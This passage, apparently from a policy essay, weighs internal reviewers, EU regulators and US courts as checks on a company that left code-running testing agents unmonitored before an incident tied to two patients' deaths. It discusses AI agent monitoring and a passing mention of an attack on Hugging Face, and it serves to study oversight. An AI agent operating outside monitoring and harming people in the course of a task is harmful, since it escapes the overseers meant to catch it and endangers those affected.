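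In an adequacy review, the reviewer would ask whether solving 30 tasks is a sensible limit and whether any agent that can run code should go unmonitored. A reviewer who read only the published framework would notice the vague wording but would not know that the managers had exempted the testing agents. A reviewer working inside the company could find that out. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine whether monitoring covers the agents that could do serious damage. The reviewer could still be wrong, particularly if every company in the industry had made the same mistake, and the company could decline to follow the recommendation.

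A regulator could have ordered the company to monitor the agents before running them again. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the EU's new powers, lists such orders among the steps the AI Office can now take. It is less certain whether that power covers a model the company has not yet released. In California, no official could have ordered the company to strengthen its framework in advance.

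An American court could still find the framework inadequate after the deaths. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose framework was no worse than its rivals'. A judgment would come too late to help the two patients, but the prospect of one may encourage some companies to write better frameworks.

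The regulator's order may also come too late. The AI Office can act only on what it knows. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In the hospital case, the reviewer inside the company was the person most likely to know about the unmonitored agents in time. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns first to the company's board and, as embedded assessments mature, to a government body if other safeguards have failed. For the order to arrive before that weekend, the reviewer would have needed a right to go to the regulator as soon as the managers refused.
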